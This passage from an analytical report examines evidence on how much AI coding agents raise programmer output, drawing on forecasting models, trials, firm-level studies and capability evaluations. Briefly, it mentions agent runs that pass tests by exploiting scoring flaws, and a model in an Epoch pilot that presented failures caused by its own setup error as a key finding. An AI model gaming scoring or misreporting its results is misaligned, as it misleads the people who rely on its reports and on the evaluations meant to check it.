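| Editing code in an editor (*Global Code Time Report*) | 11% | 1.12 |
| Writing new code (Microsoft) | 15% | 1.18 |
| Coding (Atlassian) | 16% | 1.19 |
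| Coding, testing and debugging (Microsoft) | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43 |
| Coding by AI researchers (Kwa's assumption) | 50% | 2 |

People often infer much larger speedups from the AI share. A reader of Redwood Research's post about Anthropic's 90%, for example, would have been surprised by a speedup of less than four if AI wrote 90% of the committed code. Under Amdahl's law, a fourfold speedup means AI has taken over three quarters of the whole job. Coding makes up less than that for every group in the table, so AI would also have to do much of the planning, investigating, reviewing and meeting. Engineering Enablement's *The gap between developers' ideal and actual workdays* describes a Microsoft study that divided developers' weeks into 16 activities, so AI would have a lot besides coding to take over.

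AI does help with some of those activities. An agent that finds out why a service is failing has saved hours that nobody would count as writing code. So it is better to start from an estimate of uplift, which is how many times more work programmers get done with AI than without it, and work backwards. Turning the formula round gives f = 1 − 1/uplift:

- An uplift of 1.2 means that AI has taken over 17% of the work. This is the top of the range that METR found in a recent experiment with developers.
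- An uplift of 2 means 50%.
- An uplift of 4 means 75%. This was the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff in March 2026.

At Anthropic, at least, AI's share of the code is larger than its share of the work. In January 2026, when a spokesperson put Claude's share of the company's code at 70% to 90%, Kwa guessed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research and development at the leading companies, an uplift of 1.33 to 2. Only the staff's own estimate of a fourfold uplift brings the two shares close together. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, this estimate means Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one where its technical employees worked four hours for every hour, without burning out. The post's title adds that such a gain would be reason to expect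 powerful AI much sooner, so the post evidently treats the estimate as doubtful.

Anthropic has already run into Amdahl's law, with human review becoming a bottleneck as the company produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. This shows how f can rise as AI takes on work other than writing code, but people evidently still have a lot of checking to do.

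### From eight times the code to a researcher's output

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, but engineers who can produce code easily will use more of it, as Anthropic's eightfold rise shows. Kwa tried to estimate how much more research that extra code produces.

Kwa began with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas function:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 50% and the amount of code grows eightfold while other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

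This exceeds Amdahl's limit of two because the formula lets extra code make up for a shortage of other work. A researcher might, for example, run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, like left and right shoes, a researcher who spent half the time on each could at most double both, and would have no reason to produce eight times as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold rise as evidence that extra code substitutes for other work to some extent, but it could also mean that researchers produce a lot of code that isn't worth their time.

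If researchers do spend their time sensibly, the uplift barely depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, they would shift their time away from coding. An eightfold rise in code output would then require AI to make coding about 23 times faster, with researchers spending 17% of their time on it, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code substitutes very well, they would spend 95% of their time coding at 4.2 times the old speed, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two uplifts are similar partly by coincidence, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when code output rises by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which is close to eight.

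The result depends far more on β, which Kwa set at 50% for simplicity while acknowledging substantial uncertainty about it. The uplift would be about 1.9 at 30% and about 1.4 at Atlassian's 16%. So even if an ordinary software company produced eight times as much code, its developers might get only about 40% more done.

Several other things could lower the figure:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for this, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.
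- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.
- Researchers may produce code that is barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web interface for watching agents work, and redoing a project's entire statistics for a single check.
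- Writing code with AI is fun, so people may do too much of it.

Longer code probably doesn't explain most of the rise. AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models are not much wordier than their predecessors. Extra code of little value is harder to rule out. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen by only about 2.5 times. The same formula would give an uplift of 1.6 for that rise. Rush also objected to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

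Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which under Amdahl's law would mean that AI had taken on 60% of the work. This seems plausible for Anthropic, though perhaps a little high, since the estimate relies on a line count that Anthropic itself calls an overstatement. But Kwa left out any help that AI gives with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times faster, the uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

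Research also needs computing power for experiments, so more work from researchers doesn't speed it up by the same amount. Kwa borrowed a rule of thumb from Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Under this rule, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times faster, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the speedup in its progress from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling, even though its engineers were merging several times as much code.

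### Whether automation stops short of 100%

In the growth case, the ceiling for the AI share of code is 100%, even if AI never learns to do some of programmers' tasks. The AI share of work may have a different ceiling, and forecasters disagree about what it is.

In a February 2026 research note, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa set out a model in which automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. The model covers AI R&D, the work of developing AI itself, not programming in general. It works as a loop:

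1. The capability of AI depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
2. The automated fraction f follows a logistic curve as the logarithm of effective compute rises.
3. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so each remaining task gets 1 / (1 − f) times as much of their labour. This is Amdahl's law again.
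4. The extra labour speeds up research, which makes algorithms more efficient and raises f further.

Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, though the note gives both the middle and the end of that year.

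A simple calculation with the middle values gives a similar date. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year, which raises the log-odds of f by about 0.9 a year. At that rate, f takes a little under six years to rise from 37.5% to 99%, an increase of 5.1 in log-odds, and reaches 99% in the second half of 2031. Kwa's date is somewhat later, probably because the model assumes that computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

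Kwa used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% because it is the simplest function that keeps a fraction between 0 and 1, and because it matches the intuition that once AI does more than half of the work, each further gain in capability automates a constant fraction of what is left. Kwa left out full automation as a conservative assumption, to test how much would follow without it. At 99% automation, each remaining task would get 100 times as much human labour. Because labour has only a small weight in the model compared with computing power, this alone would make research about 1.6 to 5 times faster. With the growth in computing power added, most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

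The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the ceiling above 100% in its AI Futures Model. By default, the curve for coding tasks would level off at 105%. Actual automation can't exceed 100%, but the higher ceiling means the curve crosses 100% at a definite level of capability, when AI can do every coding task. The group argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some important coding tasks that people always do better than AI, which it considers unrealistic. Kwa called the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

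The five percentage points between the two ceilings matter little at first but a great deal later. The table compares the ceilings on the same S-curve, with position measured in log-odds from the inflection point and speedup calculated from Amdahl's law.

| Distance past the inflection point | Automated, ceiling 100% | Speedup | Automated, ceiling 105% | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 52.5% | 2.1 |
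| 1 | 73% | 3.7 | 77% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 8.4 | 92% | 13 |
| 3 | 95% | 21 | 100% | no limit |

With current uplifts somewhere between one and four, nobody can tell from the data which column applies, so the argument for a ceiling above 100% is about what AI will eventually be able to do. That argument is reasonable, because it is hard to name a coding task that AI could never do, given how many it has learned since 2024. But getting there could take a long time if a few tasks turn out to be much harder than the rest, and choosing a ceiling of 105% rather than, say, 100.1% assumes that they won't. With a ceiling of 100.1%, the curve would not cross 100% until a distance of 6.9.

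For employers, the last few tasks matter more than the first 95%. On Kwa's curve, programmers are 100 times more productive at 99% automation and still indispensable. Near-complete automation would require that companies could skip the remaining tasks or leave them to AI at slightly lower quality.

Commenters on Kwa's note mainly criticized the model's curve. One set the growth in algorithmic efficiency to zero, and the model still reached 99% automation by 2045, so the result depended largely on the assumed shape of the curve and the growth in computing power. Another thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that the shape matters a great deal and that a personal view taking everything into account would be more uncertain. According to the note, the model took about 15 hours to build and probably can't be tested against earlier years,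 because AI automated so little before 2025.

### The AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project used to base the date on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon such an AI would need. According to Kwa, one uncertain setting, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

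In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave these median estimates:

- Coding uplift is now 2.
- The excess over 1, which is the gain from AI, doubles every five months.
- The Automated Coder arrives when uplift reaches 20.

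The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If that growth starts in the summer of 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. The required uplift in the group's full model is 32 in the median case, which would add three to four months.

Kokotajlo's simple extrapolation is more like Kwa's model than it seems. Under Amdahl's law, if f is the automated fraction of the work, the excess uplift is 1 / (1 − f) − 1, which equals f / (1 − f), the odds of f. If the excess grows exponentially, f follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, as in Kwa's model. An uplift of 20 therefore corresponds to 95% automation, not 100%. The dates still differ for two reasons. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time raises the log-odds by about 1.7 a year, almost twice the rate in the simple calculation for Kwa's model. Kokotajlo also stops at 95%, while Kwa reports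 the date for 99%. At Kokotajlo's pace, 99% would come in spring 2029. The comparison is loose, since Kwa's model covers all of AI R&D and Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding.

The evidence for the five-month doubling time is thin. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 1.25 with a model from September 2025 and at 4 with Mythos Preview about seven months later. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is more than three doublings. But the September sample was 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the later one was broader. Kokotajlo accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate much. That is true if they inflate the excess by the same proportion each time, but not if their enthusiasm has grown as the tools improved. Kokotajlo chose five months, a slower rate than the surveys suggest,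 partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The date depends less on today's uplift than one might expect. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take about 44 months instead of 21, moving the date to early 2030. A doubling time of ten months would delay it almost as much. With both changes, the date would be late 2033.

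The group also extrapolated time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the forecasters chose each method's inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows them down. One of the three forecasters thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Another, Eli Lifland, recalled that an earlier model had given December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone, and now thinks his own guess of 2030 looks better.

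A reader of the update raised a more basic objection, the same point Cotra makes about tractors and farmers. The reader argued that a multiplier is worth nothing without programmers, so evidence that AI can work without people should count for much more than evidence that it speeds them up.

The objection is right about uplift on its own, and the reply depends on whether AI can eventually do every coding task. If it can, uplift will rise steeply just before that happens, so an uplift of 20 is a useful warning that full automation is close. If some tasks remain out of reach, uplift could pass 20 and then 100 while the company still needed its programmers.

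## Studies of output when AI writes more of the code

Kwa and the AI Futures Project started from line counts and employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Other researchers have measured output more directly. METR timed developers on single tasks, three economists followed developers' work from writing code to releasing software, and two other economists compared the finished work of hundreds of companies. In both economics studies, the gain from AI was smaller when measured in finished software than in code written.

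### METR's trials of single tasks

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI, though the data were compatible with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Fortune that developers spent a lot of time cleaning up the AI's code to make it fit the project. Others lost time writing prompts or waiting for results.

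Because the tasks were randomly assigned, the slowdown can't have come from people saving AI for their hardest problems. But 16 people working on code they knew well are an unusual group, and the AI tools they used are now nearly two years old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no change, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

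METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks from the study that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

Holding back a few such tasks can hide most of the gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take ten hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI saves 16% of the time over all ten tasks, but none over the nine that the developer submits.

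METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, raised the overall estimate from about 6% to about 20% by using assumptions chosen to favour high speedups. Both figures are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported a few months later, though the staff were using a much newer model.

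Trials like this are getting harder to run as AI gets more useful. METR has considered running shorter, better-paid experiments and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey instead, but warned that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

### From lines of code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used Copilot. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year could have included people who used AI without leaving a trace. People also tend to adopt new tools when they are busy, so each comparison developer had to have opened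 a pull request on the matching date.

The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the gains from all three kinds of tool and expresses the total as a multiple of output before AI.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
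| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

Wordy AI code could explain part of the drop after the first row, but it would not inflate the number of commits, pull requests or releases. To check whether developers tend to adopt tools in busy periods, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison with two products that don't use AI. Subscribers to GitHub's paid Pro plan showed no lasting rise in commits. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so it runs the same way on different machines, showed a rise of 23%. Even if busy periods caused all of that 23%, most of the 109% rise for supervised agents would remain.

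The percentages probably overstate the rise in total output, because they average each developer's relative change, and the least active developers had the largest. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter. If one developer goes from one commit a week to three and another from 20 to 32, their average gain is 130%, but together they make only 67% more commits.

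The figures for releases are the least reliable in the table. They cover only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. They differ by tool, from 29% for Claude Code to about 1% for Copilot's supervised agent and almost zero for Codex. Claude Code's users may be more skilled, so the gap doesn't show that the tool itself is better.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage below with people's effort. Somebody has to assemble lines into a correct file, for example, and commits into a sensible pull request. The amount of a gain that gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, and at one the model becomes the Cobb–Douglas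 formula that Kwa used. The autocomplete results fit best with an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the stage below. With those values, multiplying a stage's input by A multiplies its output by:

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If the supply of code is unlimited, the first term vanishes and the number of files, the next stage, grows by a factor of 1.59. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives factors of 1.32 for commits, 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases. Unlimited code would therefore raise releases by only about 9%, while unlimited pull requests, which are two stages from release, would raise releases by 32%.

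This calculation assumes that people put the same effort into each stage as before, but real developers would shift their time to the stages that needed more of it. The researchers call the model highly stylised and its values only suggestive. The model underestimates the effect of supervised agents at every stage between lines and releases, probably because these agents help with more than typing. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the chain as AI improves, so the gap between code written and software released may narrow.

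The number of new programs has risen too, but their use hasn't. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may have no more attention to give, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

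### Finished work at 718 firms

App stores and public repositories miss most of the software that companies write for their own use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies some of it using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams' activity. The paper's August version covers about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The data link code on GitHub to tasks tracked in Jira, calendars, staff lists, and the use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

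Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares firms that adopted AI at different times. For example, one firm might adopt agents in June and another the following January. If monthly pull requests rise by 40 at the first firm in the second half of the year and by 15 at the second, the estimated effect is 25. This estimate is right only if pull requests would have risen equally at both firms without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay adoption by very different amounts at different firms, for reasons unrelated to growth. But a firm that hurries its approvals may also be changing in other ways.

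After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Assistants had smaller effects (12%, 9% and 5%), and only the effect on commits was statistically significant. These are averages over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools. If only half the engineers used agents and the rest carried on as before, a 30% rise for the firm would mean a 60% rise among the users.

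Two measures of finished work rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues, which teams close once the code is in use, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Their results rule out an increase of more than 12%, so finished work can't have grown as fast as the amount of code. Issues could have become bigger, which would hide a gain, so they trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change.

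Jellyfish suggests other reasons a real gain might not appear in these counts. Engineers may use the time they save for old maintenance problems or extra testing, which has value even if it closes no more issues. Cautious companies may also give AI their bug backlogs instead of the features customers are waiting for.

The data end in March 2026, before the steepest rise in agents' pull requests on GitHub. An update to the paper dated 14 November extends the records to August. In a blog post on the update, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) reports that agents raised lines of code by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%. The economists call the increase in resolved issues borderline. The update covers 720,542 developers at 655 firms, figures that Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) also gives.

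The new estimate for finished work is above the 12% that the August version had ruled out. Five more months with better agents may explain this, although the set of firms also changed. In the newer figures, a little over a third of the rise in pull requests carried through to finished work. "No detectable gain" was a fair description of the period up to March, but it is probably out of date.

### Employment at the same firms

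Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. For agents, they rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff (counted from LinkedIn) or more than 13.8% in its engineers (counted from activity on Jellyfish).

An average firm with 200 engineers could have lost 27 of them because of agents without the study detecting it. But if coding were an engineer's whole job, a firm that wanted no more code than before could have responded to the 30% rise by cutting 23% of its engineers. The typical firm evidently cut nowhere near that many.

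Firms may need longer, since most had used agents for about a year at most. Who gets hired can also change while the total stays stable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs had fallen well behind their less-exposed peers.

Employers may also have asked for more code. Chen and Stratton classified about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms in an earlier study of assistants, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* Before AI, 54% of an engineer's monthly tasks were coding that needs little knowledge of the company, the kind of work AI helps with most. Adopting assistants raised that share by one percentage point. Engineers who could code faster mostly got more coding to do and did not shift towards planning or strategy. Agents may have a different effect because they take over whole tasks.

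### Why code waits for review

Chen and Stratton trace much of the gap between code and finished work to code review. *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written Pipeline Mag article on the August version, reports that the average review took 49% longer after firms adopted agents and that reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request. Reviewers asked for changes to about 25% of pull requests, up from 13%. The share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14%.

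Pull requests did not get significantly longer, so reviewers were not just reading more lines in each one. Pipeline Mag infers that agents' drafts need more repair than people's did, but stricter approval rules could have the same effect. A junior engineer told the economists that AI-generated code began to require senior approval after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer could approve changes on that project, and that engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week.

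If poor drafts cause the delay, better models should shorten it without any change in how firms work. If firms' caution causes it, the delay will last until they trust AI-written code enough to relax their rules, which could be long after the code is good enough.

In the November version, Woodruff reports that labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If all the time taken from coding went into review, engineers spent about twice as long coding as reviewing before agents arrived, and almost equal time on each afterwards. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching the extra faults. However, the paper has no data on outages, and the firms studied, which pay for engineering analytics, may be more disciplined than the average firm.

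Many engineers also say review holds up delivery. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of those surveyed, 45% said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Review had slowed down since their teams adopted AI, according to 38%, while 25% said it had sped up. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a problem. But the answers agree with Jellyfish's records, which don't depend on opinion.

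In the survey, 67% of respondents said that pull requests had become larger, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant growth in size. Respondents may be remembering the few very large ones, or their firms may differ from Jellyfish's customers.

### Whether AI will take over review

The gap between code and finished work could close quickly if AI learns to review code as well as it writes it. In Chen and Stratton's simulation in the November version, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review stays at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%, to more than four times today's level. In their model, much of the potential gain therefore depends on review.

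The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's retrospective test, in which Claude caught a third of past bugs that the company's engineers had missed. The test can't show whether Claude would also catch the bugs that people do find, which it would have to do before it could replace human reviewers. The result also leaves out the number of false alarms, each of which takes someone's time. It supports adding an AI reviewer much more strongly than removing the human one.

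Better AI-written code would also help. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company expects it to be better than human code within a year. If other firms see the same improvement, reviewers will have less code to send back.

Most companies have so far added AI review on top of human review. Nearly 80% of the firms in the August data had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools appeared on 10.8% of pull requests and wrote 23.3% of the comments. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review the code those agents had written. Yet 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code, and 74% said a person always or usually checked what an AI reviewer flagged.

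Vendors' figures can make automated review look better than it is. Jellyfish compared 18 of its developers who used Bugbot, an AI reviewer, with 54 who didn't, over 53 days in early 2026. Bugbot users opened an average of 38.2 pull requests each, compared with 18.4 for non-users. But the users' pull requests averaged 268 lines, compared with 1,481 for non-users, so users submitted roughly 10,000 lines each and non-users roughly 27,000. The users may have worked on different things or split their work into smaller pieces. Jellyfish acknowledges that selection may have played a role.

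A more realistic route to automation is to let AI approve safe changes and send risky ones to people. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes already ship without human review. CodeRabbit records the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers ship risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends them back to human reviewers until their record improves. Few companies could safely copy this today. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached users, and 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention.

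Besides looking for faults, reviewers judge whether a change suits the rest of the system and whether it will cause problems later. In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. An agent can read an entire codebase faster than any newcomer, but some of what those reviewers know, such as why the team rejected an earlier design, may not be written down.

In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer similarly argues that AI can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. By that reasoning, AI will probably take over finding faults well before it can be trusted to approve changes. Even if review were fully automated, the later stages in Demirer and colleagues' model would remain, because a team would still have to turn accepted changes into a product that people want.

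## Tests of the work still left to people

When AI writes most of the code, the work left to people ranges from small repairs to deciding what a company should build. Anthropic describes how its own staff move through this range. New employees fix a fault somebody else has identified, such as a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth the team's time. Researchers have tested AI thoroughly on the simplest of these tasks but have much less evidence about the senior decisions, where it may take months to learn who was right.

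### METR's time horizons

METR bases its time horizons on tasks that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours counts as a 4-hour task.
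2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.
3. METR fits its logistic curve to the agent's results to find the 50% horizon.

The horizon describes task difficulty, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs in a row, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task.

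By May 2026 METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder set of tasks in November, which produced the 27-hour horizon. That is about three and a half working days, and it applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a working month of 160 hours around August 2027, well within the five years METR had forecast in 2025.

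The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer. The times for long tasks are the least reliable, because in an earlier version of the test METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

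Another reanalysis makes the recent growth look more impressive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons had reached about an hour by early 2025, so almost all the growth since then has come in the harder range.

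A model with a 27-hour horizon could not necessarily do every three-day job at a company. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who had worked on the code for years might need far less time. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over tasks with very different results. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of around that length and failed every time on another third. Trying again would not have helped with the tasks it always failed, and an employer would need to know in advance which those were.

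Code that passes automatic tests can also fall short of what a project needs. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent on 18 issues from two open-source projects. The agent did substantially worse when people judged the whole result by hand than it did on the original programmers' tests. METR suspected that this helped explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a one-hour time horizon while experienced developers worked more slowly with AI in METR's 2025 trial.

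### Tasks that need human graders

METR's November tests also included work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found models improving on hard-to-score tasks, but they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task much like deciding what software to build, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful.

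Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Its five categories of task included graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

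The mistakes would have been hard to catch without reading the work closely. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was simple. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement.

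In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer ones from the same two companies. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

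Fable's score of 82% doesn't mean that AI could do 82% of the work at Epoch, since the missing 18% may contain the hardest requirements and somebody has to read everything to find the faults. But the score was 17 points above Fable 5.1's a few weeks earlier, which is fast progress if the two rounds were comparable. Epoch has also dropped basic charts from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work.

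Epoch is a small research organisation with its own standards, and much of what it tested was not programming. A software company would probably have more tasks that models do well, but its programmers would also have some that models do badly, such as using a few complaints to work out what customers want.

### Delegated work at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can test agents on tasks their staff assign every day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in.

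| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a logistic curve like METR's to the two October figures, using the middle of each band, gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. That is a fast rise, but 2.2 hours is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The calculation is rough, and OpenAI warns that researchers changed what they delegated during those months, which could account for some of the improvement.

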